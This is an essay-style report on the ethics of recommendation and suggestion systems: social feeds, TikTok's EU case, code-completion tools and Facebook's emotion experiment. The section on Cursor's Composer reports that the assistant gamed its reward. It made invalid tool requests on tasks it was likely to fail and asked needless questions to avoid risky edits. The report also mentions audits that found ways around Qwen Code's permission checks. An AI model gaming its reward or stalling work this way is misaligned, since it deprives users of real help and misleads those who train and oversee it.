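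According to studies cited by Milli and colleagues, people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests they went looking for those channels. This research has weakened another common accusation, that YouTube's recommendations led viewers step by step to political extremism.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one used X more and shifted towards conservative positions on some questions, including the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. People who moved the other way did not shift back. Neither change significantly affected party loyalty or hostility towards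 the other party.

The researchers have a good explanation for this asymmetry. The ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was switched off. If this is right, an experiment that only switches ranking off, like the one at Facebook and Instagram, may find no effect because the ranking has already changed whom people follow. It would also mean a chronological feed does not reliably show what people would have chosen for themselves.

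The result is weaker evidence about engagement ranking in general. The researchers found that X's algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional media. The experiment tested that whole system, so it cannot separate the effect of predicting engagement from the effects of X's other choices or of who was posting there in 2023.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which a browser extension reordered the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For some people, the extension moved up posts that expressed undemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party, and for others it moved them down. This changed how warmly people felt towards the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, with no detectable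 difference between Democrats and Republicans.

Together with the audit, this supports the view that ranking by engagement raises the share of hostile posts, and that seeing more of them makes people slightly more hostile. But no single experiment has tested both steps, and 2 points is a small change. Whether it matters depends on how long it lasts and how many people it affects. The same question arose over Facebook's 2014 study of users' emotions.

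Experiments that change individual users' feeds can also miss harms that affect all users. If politicians and publishers write angrier posts because those posts rank higher, people with a chronological feed see them too, so comparing these people with those who have a ranked feed will not reveal the harm. The finding that ranking has little effect on attitudes is therefore good evidence about the effect of changing one person's feed, but weaker evidence about the effect of changing everyone's.

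### The case for trusting what people do

Defenders of engagement ranking can point out that people use ranked feeds more. Twitter's own randomised experiments found that users spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, and the experiments at Meta and X found the same. Twitter also let people switch to a chronological feed, so those who disliked the ranking could easily avoid it.

Behaviour also has an advantage over surveys because people give up time for what they view. Someone may tell a researcher that they want less anger and more science because that seems the respectable answer, or because they are wrong about themselves. The feed built from stated preferences had its own faults, so a company that used it would be choosing one imperfect measure over another.

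Ranking also does a lot of good. According to Narayanan, Instagram users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds by 2016, so Instagram needed some way to choose which 30% they saw. Ranking helps people find subjects too small to have their own account, such as new restaurants in Princeton, and helps unknown musicians find an audience. A chronological feed still favours accounts that already have many followers, so it isn't neutral either.

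The model of Kleinberg and colleagues can make this defence more precise. In it, impulse affects how long a visit lasts, but users decide deliberately whether to visit. Return visits are therefore better evidence of benefit than time spent, because a person who keeps coming back must expect to gain something. The gain may be small, however. The user in the table who views nine posts for a net benefit of 1 will return just as reliably as one who gains 5.

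That argument also assumes that people can predict how a visit will go. If they underestimate how long they will stay, they may keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy afterwards, and some were happier. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that frequent use proves a large benefit, although some people could benefit a great deal even if the average user does not.

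Companies can replace a poor behavioural measure with a better one. YouTube ranked videos by click-through rate until 2012, when it switched to watch time because creators were attracting clicks with misleading or sexualised thumbnails. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year. In that case, measuring behaviour for longer corrected the short-term result, as the defence would predict. But Narayanan observes that a company makes countless changes to its feed and can test only a few of them for that long.

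Revealed preference is a reasonable starting point for adults choosing among ordinary posts. It is less convincing when the user is a child, when impulse plays a large part, or when surveys contradict it, as they did for political tweets.

### American trials over addictive design

Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that thousands of young people, school districts and public authorities in the United States have sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, accusing them of designing their apps to encourage compulsive use. Two plaintiffs, who say they began watching YouTube at three and using the other apps at around nine, blame features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. The companies deny that they designed their products to addict anyone.

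Features such as autoplay differ from the ranking formula, but the two work together. Autoplay removes a moment when the user's deliberate side could decide to stop, and it does more harm when the user would regret watching the next video.

In the first case to reach a jury, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded a young woman $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

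*'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes one campaigner as saying after the verdict that "Big Tech's free rein to addict and harm children is over". The jury found only that two companies had failed to take reasonable care and had harmed one young woman. It did not decide that ranking by engagement is wrong, or that it harms most users. A higher court could also reverse the verdict on legal grounds unrelated to whether she was harmed.

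Most of the later cases have ended without a ruling. The next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies. In August Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram to settle the claims of 47 states (PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). Claims Journal puts the total at up to $18 billion and also counts some territories. The settlement cut short a federal trial in California where Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was expected to testify (Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026)). At the end of October a second Los Angeles trial was due to continue against Snap alone, because the other companies had settled.

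A payment of that size suggests that Meta thought it might lose, but companies also settle to avoid publicity and uncertainty, so the sum does not measure the harm. The changes to Meta's apps may protect children whether or not it would have lost. The largest penalty of the year, $25 billion in New Mexico, came after a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech, so it is not evidence about feeds. Meta says it will appeal.

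### The European case against TikTok's feed

The European Commission has challenged the ranking itself. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design had broken this law. It objected to the infinite scroll, which it thought could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July the Commission issued preliminary findings about the protection of minors' accounts.

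The third set of findings, in November, concerned the "For You" feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more the feed recommends similar ones, even when those videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reported in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called this the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

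The investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day". Officials said that such videos can seem harmless one at a time but do damage when a vulnerable person sees hundreds of them. This is a serious problem for any system that scores each video separately, because the sequence can be harmful even when every prediction is accurate and every video is acceptable. TikTok tries to vary the feed, but the Commission says that its methods are ineffective and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

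The Commission obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. It has kept its testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge the evidence. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, and could be fined up to 6% of its annual revenue.

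The death of Chase Nasca raises the question of what TikTok owed to users who did not receive its safety measures. Nasca, aged 16, died by suicide in February 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. Martin writes that an internal TikTok review obtained by Bloomberg found that he had been in a control group of about 10% of users, from whom TikTok withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. These facts do not prove that the feed caused his death or that the changes would have saved him. A control group lets a company learn whether a precaution works, but a company that already suspects a grave danger has much less reason to keep the group so large or to continue the test for long.

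The Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and to give more weight to what users explicitly say they want. The audit of Twitter suggests that this could make a feed less angry, but also that explicit preferences have their own biases. Explicit preferences are also scarce, because people watch far more videos than they rate. A proposed EU law, the KIDS Act, would forbid platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. That wording doesn't specify how much weight other signals must have, so a platform might comply while changing very little.

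Explicit preferences can resolve part of the dispute about overriding people's choices for their own good. When someone with an eating disorder tells TikTok to stop showing weight-loss videos and then watches the next one to the end, the company has conflicting evidence about what that person wants. It can act on the request without deciding what is good for them. A user who asks for more of the videos is a harder case, because withholding them would go against both what the person does and what the person says.

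## Code completion and the case for light scrutiny

Code completion is a good test of the view that some suggestion features need very little scrutiny, because a programmer usually knows what the next few lines of code should do and can run them to check. By contrast, people often scroll through a feed with no particular aim, which makes it hard to tell whether the feed served them well.

### What the tools predict

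In GitHub Copilot and similar tools, the editor sends a language model the code around the cursor, and the model predicts what the programmer will type next. The prediction appears as grey text. Pressing Tab accepts it, and pressing Escape or typing something else dismisses it. Programmers can also switch the feature off in the settings. Since 2025, some editors have offered "next edit suggestions", which can propose changes elsewhere in the file or in other files. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tab, Tab, Bug* that these draw on what the programmer has recently viewed, edited and undone.

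Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code and Alibaba's Qwen Code take instructions in plain language, then edit files and run commands. When the assistant finishes, it may predict the user's next instruction. After fixing a bug, for example, Qwen Code might suggest "run the tests". Both products get the suggestion from a general language model, usually the one the user is already working with. ByteDance, by contrast, trained a model specifically to write follow-up questions that people would click.

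According to Qwen's *Followup Suggestions*, its software discards predictions that are longer than 12 words, merely praise the assistant's work ("looks good") or sound like the assistant ("Let me…"). It allows single words only for common commands, such as "yes", "commit" and "push". Neither Qwen's product nor Anthropic's suggests anything after an error or in planning mode. Anthropic also skips some suggestions to save money, and shows fewer to users who have left many in a row unused.

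| | Claude Code | Qwen Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tab or right arrow | Puts the suggestion in the input box | Puts the suggestion in the input box |
| Enter | Submits the suggestion once it is in the box | Accepts the suggestion and submits it immediately |
| Typing | Dismisses the suggestion | Dismisses the suggestion |
| Turning the feature off | The "Prompt suggestions" switch in the settings menu | The `ui.enableFollowupSuggestions` setting |

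### The argument for light scrutiny

A bad completion does very little harm. The programmer reads a line, sees that it is wrong and keeps typing. If they accept it by mistake, they can delete it, and a failed test or a colleague's review may catch the mistake if they don't notice it. Under the Hand formula, a precaution against such a small harm is worth taking only if it imposes almost no burden.

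The programmer can also judge the suggestion better than anyone at the company, because they know what the program is for. They see the whole suggestion before accepting it, and they soon find out whether it works. Their choice should therefore reflect a considered preference much more closely than a click on a headline does. If a competent adult wants to write a loop in a clumsy but familiar way, a company that steers them towards its preferred style is being paternalistic about their own work.

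Careful review also takes time that people could spend examining something more dangerous. An engineer could use a week spent on whether grey-text code suggestions respect programmers' autonomy to review a feed that shows teenagers videos about suicide. If every small feature needs an ethical review, staff may come to treat even important reviews as paperwork.

Delay has a downside too, because these tools help people. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) cites three pre-2025 field experiments with 4,867 developers. Those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained the most.

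### What acceptance rates measure

The best-known evidence for judging completion by acceptance comes from GitHub itself. In early 2022, its researchers surveyed people who were trying out Copilot and matched 2,047 responses to their usage records. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) combined the answers to 12 questions into a score for how productive people felt. Users accepted 27% of suggestions, and acceptance rate predicted the score better than any other single measure, including how much accepted code remained unchanged up to ten minutes later.

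The correlation was only 0.24, however, so acceptance accounted for about 6% of the variation in how productive people felt. Ziegler and colleagues recommend using it for coarse monitoring, which seems right. It might show that a new version has made things worse for thousands of users, but it can't show that a particular programmer is better off.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its completion model, Tab, directly on what users accept and reject. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a model that should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The model earns 0.75 points for an accepted suggestion, loses 0.25 for a rejected one and gets nothing for staying silent. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

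0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward shows nothing otherwise. Cursor's actual formula also depends on the suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

In 2025 Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Suppose users had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model. In the same situations, the new one would show 79 and users would still accept about 25, so they would get as much help as before while rejecting 54 suggestions instead of 75. Training on predicted choices made this feature less intrusive, whereas Cici's training rewarded it for showing three questions whether or not the user needed any.

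GitHub had less success with acceptance as a target. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the original Copilot aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate, but this could favour many short, simple suggestions. A programmer who needs five lines is more likely to accept a correct first line than all five, because a longer suggestion is more likely to contain an error.

In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this bias. They trained a model on records from 535 Copilot users to predict acceptance, then gave it correct solutions to 164 programming problems, cut off at every possible point. When at least the first line of the solution was already on the screen, the model often rated a fragment as more likely to be accepted than the full solution. For more than 60 problems, the highest-rated version stopped within the first fifth of the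 solution, and for at least 40 it was a single word or symbol. The model had learned only from Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short.

GitHub now also counts how many characters users accept and keep. An early model trained with a broader set of rewards wrote too many comments (notes for human readers that don't affect how the program runs), so GitHub began to penalise unnecessary ones. Users accepted and kept 20% more characters from the version GitHub eventually released, and its acceptance rate was 12% higher.

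A defender of light scrutiny can fairly cite this episode. Programmers noticed that the suggestions were poor and complained, and GitHub changed its target without anyone having to settle whether acceptance was morally neutral. But that kind of correction works only for faults that users notice.

### Insecure code that works

A login page with a security flaw still lets legitimate users in. The programmer runs it, sees that it works and moves on, and the flaw may go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

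Research on Copilot from before 2025 gave mixed results. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) reports that about 40% of the 1,689 programs Copilot wrote in one study were vulnerable, though the researchers had built the tasks around dangerous weaknesses. In another study, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. Other experiments from the same period found a smaller effect, or an improvement on complex tasks.

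More recent figures are still high. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of AI-written code samples failed security checks, and newer and larger models did no better. It also cites an analysis of 7,703 public GitHub files attributed to AI, 12.1% of which had at least one detectable weakness. These figures don't show whether people would have written safer code unaided.

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, tested this with 44 professional developers. Each did one task with Copilot and a different one without it, and all knew the researchers would check their code for security. On the harder task, connecting a program to a user's Gmail account, the share who produced working code rose from 45% without Copilot to 91% with it. The average time fell from 62 minutes to 23.

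None of the solutions to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. On the easier task, connecting to a server, nobody made the program check that the server's name matched its security certificate, so an attacker could have impersonated it. Few developers realised their work was insecure. They acknowledged it in three cases with Copilot and eight without, a difference that could be due to chance. Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so current assistants may do better.

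This experiment does not fully support either side. Copilot helped people a great deal and did not make their code significantly less secure, so it would be unfair to blame it for weaknesses they would have introduced anyway. But the mistakes were serious and nearly invisible to the people who accepted the code, and the case for light scrutiny depends on mistakes being easy to see and doing little harm.

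A survey by Lyu and colleagues suggests why people miss such mistakes. Of 269 respondents, most of them professional developers, 81.1% had seen insecure next-edit suggestions. Only 28.6% always reviewed suggestions thoroughly, while 32.0% skimmed or rarely checked them. More than half accepted some code because it looked "clean", and 12.3% specifically checked for security problems. About a third of the respondents worked in cybersecurity, so other programmers may check even less often.

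If programmers don't notice a security weakness, training on acceptance can't discourage it. In Cursor's example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points whether or not it is secure. None of these studies tested whether training on acceptance makes code less secure, but it is more certain that rewarding acceptance alone doesn't encourage safer code.

Some errors are also harder to reverse than they seem. Lyu and colleagues tested four commercial editors in a scenario where a programmer had typed insecure code and then undone it. The editors could still draw on the deleted code, and their next suggestions were insecure in 36 of 40 trials. The researchers designed the scenario to provoke this failure, so it is probably much rarer in ordinary work. They also describe a reported incident where a developer briefly opened a file containing a secret key, and the editor later suggested the key as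 plain text elsewhere in the project. If the developer had accepted the suggestion and published the code, deleting the key would not have made it secret again.

### Feeling faster and being faster

GitHub's early study measured how productive people felt, which can differ from how much they get done. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had experienced developers work on their own open-source projects and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. On average, the developers thought AI had made them faster, overestimating the time it saved them by about 40 percentage points.

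That slowdown no longer applies to the tools people use. In METR's next experiment, which began in August 2025, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18% for developers who had taken part before and by 4% for new recruits. Both results were compatible with a small slowdown. They probably understate the benefit, because 30% to 50% of the developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR thinks developers were probably gaining more from AI by early 2026, but it can't establish how much from its data.

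People may still overestimate the gain. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Their median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because a researcher might use AI to spend an hour building an elaborate dashboard that would not have been worth building by hand. METR also examined seven people who gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater gain in value. It could inspect published work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

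Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found a similar gap across studies published since 2023. AI assistants looked beneficial in 71.1% of results based on developers' perceptions and in 54.5% of results based on objective measures. Only 14.3% of the objective results were negative, and most of the rest showed no effect. This suggests that developers' enthusiasm is often exaggerated but usually has some basis.

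Overestimating a tool's benefits is hardly morally wrong, and someone may reasonably prefer a tool that makes work pleasant even if it saves no time. The finding does weaken the claim that programmers can judge the results for themselves. They can usually tell whether a line of code does what they meant, but they are less reliable at judging whether the tool saved them time, and worse still at noticing security flaws.

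### Why stakes depend on use

The same code completion can appear in a student's game and in hospital software that calculates doses. If it contains a mistake, the student may lose an evening, but a patient could be injured. Like the recipient of an email written with suggestions, the patient had no chance to reject the suggestion.

The type of product is still a useful starting point, since most completions are routine and nobody could review each one. A company can look for signs of riskier use, such as code that handles passwords, payments or encryption, and check suggestions more carefully there. The great majority of suggestions would get no extra checks.

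The stakes also depend on what happens after a user accepts a suggestion. In Claude Code, pressing Tab puts the text in a box, where the user can read or change it before submitting. In Qwen Code, pressing Enter submits the suggestion at once, and the assistant may begin to act on it. This will rarely matter with "run the tests", but "push" tells the assistant to send code to a shared repository, where colleagues may start using it. A person who presses Enter out of habit could trigger this without having properly read the word.

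Other safeguards may still stop the assistant. Qwen Code can ask for permission before it runs a command, and it hides suggestions while the request is pending, so it can't suggest "yes" as the answer. The protection depends on which actions the user has already allowed.

Qwen Code also has an experimental option, off by default, to start carrying out a suggestion before the user accepts it. When it is on, the assistant works on a temporary copy of the files and can use only certain tools. Qwen's *Prompt Suggestion Implementation Status* records that audits during this stage of development found more than 20 problems, including ways around the permission checks, and that the developers fixed them. Careful review was clearly worthwhile once the software could act on its suggestions, even though the user still sees the same few grey words.

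Cursor made a similar move in 2026 when it extended Tab's training method to Composer, an assistant that edits files and runs commands, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In an A/B test, users kept 2.28% more of the assistant's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool requests, so Composer learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask unnecessary questions to avoid risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems and changed the reward. A company could reasonably have given Tab only a light review, but it would have been wrong to assume the same review was enough for Composer.

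### The difference between minor and neutral

Even Cursor's simple example contains a value judgement. With a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and a penalty of 0.25 for a rejected one, one acceptance offsets three rejections. A programmer who loses their train of thought at every interruption might want to see only suggestions with more than a 50% chance of being accepted, which would give acceptances and rejections equal weight. Acceptance data can show how often people take suggestions, but not how much an interruption should count.

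This choice is minor. Either threshold would be defensible, and the decision doesn't need an ethics committee's review. But it isn't neutral, since it favours some programmers over others. The distinction matters because a company that calls its target neutral has no reason to look at it again. Calling it minor is a claim about its consequences, so the company should reconsider when those consequences change, as they do when completions start to alter several files at once or a keystroke starts to run commands.

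Light scrutiny can include some checks that take little effort. After their experiment, Mousavi and colleagues asked Copilot to review and improve the security of the code it had helped write. It fixed 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption and 42% of the missing checks on the server's name, though it left several weaknesses in the Gmail task. A code editor could run such a review automatically on sensitive code. Lyu and colleagues recommend displaying a security assessment beside each suggestion before the user accepts it. Constant warnings would soon distract programmers as much as bad completions do, so it would probably be better to show them only for serious problems.

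The objection about paternalism has little force against checks like these, because the programmer can still accept the code. A warning about a flaw helps someone who wants a secure program to write one.

Claude Code already has an optional feature designed to tell users what they may have missed rather than predict what they will choose. Its "You should know" notes point out, for example, a compromise the assistant made without mentioning it or a result that may be wrong. Each check counts towards the user's usage limits or bill, which may be why Anthropic leaves the notes off by default. Users who never change the settings will therefore normally see predictions of what they would type next, but not these notes.

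## Facebook's emotion experiment and the scrutiny of small effects

A bad code completion usually does very little harm, and the same is probably true of a notorious Facebook experiment. In January 2012 the company hid some emotional posts from hundreds of thousands of users to see whether their own posts would change, and found a very slight change. The results caused an outcry when they appeared in 2014, although Facebook had long been choosing which posts people saw. Defenders of such experiments have asked why a one-week test should need more scrutiny than the ranking that users get every day.

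### What Facebook changed and what happened

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Friends post more than anyone can read, so Facebook's ranking already left some posts out of each person's feed. For one week, Facebook also hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another. Each time a user loaded the feed, Facebook hid each such post with a probability between 10% and 90%, depending on the user's ID number. A hidden post could appear on the next visit, and people could always find it on the friend's page.

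Software classed a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained one from a negative list. By this count, 46.8% of posts were positive and 22.4% were negative. Each group had its own control group, from which Facebook hid a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. The table shows the differences from the control groups.

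| What Facebook hid | Positive words (percentage points) | Negative words (percentage points) | Total words written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some positive posts | −0.10 | +0.04 | −3.3% |
| Some negative posts | +0.06 | −0.07 | −0.3% |

A drop of 0.10 percentage points is one fewer positive word in every thousand. People who posted wrote about 200 words each that week, so hiding positive posts led them to write roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, while the audit of Twitter's feed found that ranking raised expressed anger by 0.47 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues give the smallest effect as 0.001, though their other figures imply about 0.01.

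Word counts are also an imperfect measure of feelings. "I'm not happy" contains a positive word, and people may write in a more subdued tone because their friends do, without feeling any worse. Kramer and colleagues argue that simple imitation can't explain the result, because people who saw fewer negative posts also used more positive words. Their argument is reasonable, but they didn't ask participants how they felt.

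The effect on how much people wrote was larger. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote 3.3% less. Kramer and colleagues present the study partly as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. A company that ranks posts by predicted engagement has a commercial reason to use such a result, and can do so without publishing anything.

### The complaints about consent

Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies two main complaints, that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the study's ethics. Kramer and colleagues had written that accepting Facebook's data policy amounted to informed consent. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked at the time, decided that the project did not fall under its programme for protecting research subjects because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

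In July 2014 the journal published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* by its editor-in-chief (Verma, 2014). Verma explained that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the Common Rule, the US federal policy on research with human subjects. The editors had thought it appropriate to publish the paper, but Verma was concerned that Facebook's practices might have been "not fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent" and letting people opt out.

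Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019) recount in *Unexpected expectations* that Facebook and the experiment's lead author apologised, and that the reaction had surprised them. One of the researchers received hundreds of worried emails.

A commentary on KevinMD (2014) pointed out an odd incentive. Facebook attracted ethical criticism because it tried to answer a general scientific question and published the answer. Experiments that only improve its product get less scrutiny, though they probably carry more risk for users and, because Facebook keeps the findings to itself, bring less benefit to society.

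### The "A/B illusion"

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks that much of the hostility to such experiments rests on a mistake, which she has called the "A/B illusion". People would accept either practice A or practice B for everyone, but they object when someone randomly gives half the people A and half B to find out which is better, even though nobody gets anything they would have objected to as a general policy. If a company needs no consent to impose A or B on everyone, it is hard to see why comparing them would need it.

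Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants to test whether people judge this way. In the first, people read about a hospital director who wanted to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. In one version the director would print the precautions on doctors' badges, in another the director would put up posters in the treatment rooms, and in a third the director would run an experiment to compare the two. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

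The participants' explanations fit the idea of an illusion. In the four experiments where the researchers analysed these explanations, 18% of those who read about a test complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy. Only one of the 791 people who read about an untested policy called it an experiment on people. Healthcare workers showed the same pattern as the public.

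Objections to tests were also common outside hospitals, but these results have a simpler possible explanation.

| Subject | Objected to A | Objected to B | A and B added together | Objected to the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic testing | 15.5% | 8.8% | 24.3% | 21.2% |
| Self-driving cars | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

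Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, illustrate it with desserts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but an experiment that hands out both at random is unacceptable to 60%, even though they object only to one of the desserts and not to experiments. In all four rows above, the share of people who objected to the test was smaller than the shares who objected to each policy added together, so dislike of the policies could account for all the objections to the test. When Dietvorst and colleagues re-analysed seven of the nine scenarios, they estimated that people would have rated their less-liked policy at 3.44 on average, about the same as the test (3.48).

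Meyer's group answered by asking the same people about both policies and the test. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) found in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* that 24% of 1,955 participants objected to the test but to neither policy, which the dessert explanation can't account for. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the test below even the policy they liked less. But while 44% ranked the test as the worst of the three options, 37% ranked it the best.

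Later studies have not settled how general experiment aversion is. Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* reports that Nina Mazar and two colleagues found it in only one of seven studies, the one that copied the original exactly. The other six used different wording, more ways to respond, and participants from several Western countries. In *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply that Mazar's team changed so many things at once that nobody can tell which one mattered. For *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 other Americans about medical and public health experiments. Depending on the scenario, 28% to 57% rated the experiment below both of the policies it compared, but on average respondents showed no significant aversion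 to trials of new COVID-19 drugs or vaccines.

People may also disapprove of an experiment and still choose it. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) studied a German programme that helps low-income households replace old fridges. When people were asked to pick the most moral way to encourage households to take part, only 39% picked an experiment. Of 500 other people who were told that their choice might be carried out for 200 households, 72% chose one. This second group might later earn money by predicting the results, which gave some of them a reason to want better information.

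A substantial minority of people therefore seem to show the illusion in some situations, but it is not a general dislike of experiments. None of these studies included questions about feeds or suggested replies.

It also fits Facebook's experiment less well than it first appears. Dietvorst and colleagues think the famous controversies arose because people would have disliked what the companies did even as a general policy. Few users would accept a feed designed to hide their friends' good news. In Facebook's defence, it was unclear in 2012 which condition was worse for people. Some researchers had suggested that happy posts make readers feel worse by comparison, in which case the group that saw fewer would have benefited.

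### Whether the test or the routine needs more review

If people judge inconsistently, the inconsistency alone doesn't show which judgement they should change. They could apply the same standard to both by reviewing routine ranking more strictly or experiments less strictly.

The risk to users comes from changes to their feeds, and a permanent change can expose more users for longer than a test does. If Facebook had hidden positive posts from a billion users for a year, it would have affected them for about 75,000 times as many user-weeks as the experiment did. It would also have had no comparison group for checking whether anyone was worse off. A rule that required review only for tests would give companies a reason to make changes without testing them. Meyer and colleagues give the example of Pearson, an education company that drew criticism for randomly showing encouraging messages to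 students at some schools. Students who saw no messages attempted more problems. Without the test, Pearson might have shown the messages to everyone.

By the same reasoning, if defenders of routine optimisation think leaving out a post is too trivial to need anyone's approval when a ranking model does it, they should find it no more serious when a researcher does. Everyday ranking also decides which emotional posts people see, so if critics can show that the experiment put vulnerable people at risk, the ranking needs the same examination.

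Some tests do need more scrutiny than an ordinary launch. A researcher may include a condition that nobody would release, in order to find out how bad its effect is. Or a company may already believe that one version is safer, as TikTok apparently did when it withheld protective changes from a control group that included Chase Nasca. Meyer's argument covers neither case, because it applies only when both options are acceptable and nobody knows which is better. Both cases are concerning because of what the company expected to happen to users, and that would be just as concerning if it released the worse version to everyone.

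Consent is harder to deal with, because someone might accept a ranked feed but resent being studied, even if the posts were identical. Not wanting to be studied is reasonable, and a company could respect that by telling users clearly that it runs experiments and letting them opt out. But a model that ranks by engagement learns from every user's reactions all the time, so the same objection applies to routine optimisation.

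### The US exemption for harmless experiments

American research rules already relax when little can go wrong. The regulation published by HHS (2020), the US Department of Health and Human Services, exempts "benign behavioral interventions" from most of the Common Rule. The exemption came after Facebook's experiment, and it has several conditions:

- The participants are adults who agree in advance to the intervention and to the collection of data.
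- The intervention is brief, harmless, painless and not physically invasive, and is unlikely to have a significant lasting bad effect.
- The researcher has no reason to think that people will find it offensive or embarrassing.
- The data come only from what participants say, write or type, or from audio or video recordings of them.
- The records don't readily identify people, or disclosing them would do no serious damage, or a review board has checked the privacy protections.

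If researchers want to mislead people about the purpose of a study, the participants must first agree to being misled.

Advice published by HHS (2017) shows how strictly a federal committee would apply these words. "Brief" means a few minutes to a few hours, all on one day. In one example, researchers randomly assign business students to browse a social network or a news site, then time how long they persist with an unsolvable puzzle. This qualifies if the students agreed to take part and the data are anonymous. Playing music in nursing-home bedrooms every night for two weeks doesn't qualify because, though harmless, it isn't brief. Changing the timing of a pedestrian crossing to film people's reactions doesn't qualify because they haven't agreed in advance. A simulated dating app that rejects every student doesn't qualify even if the students agreed, because many would feel humiliated.

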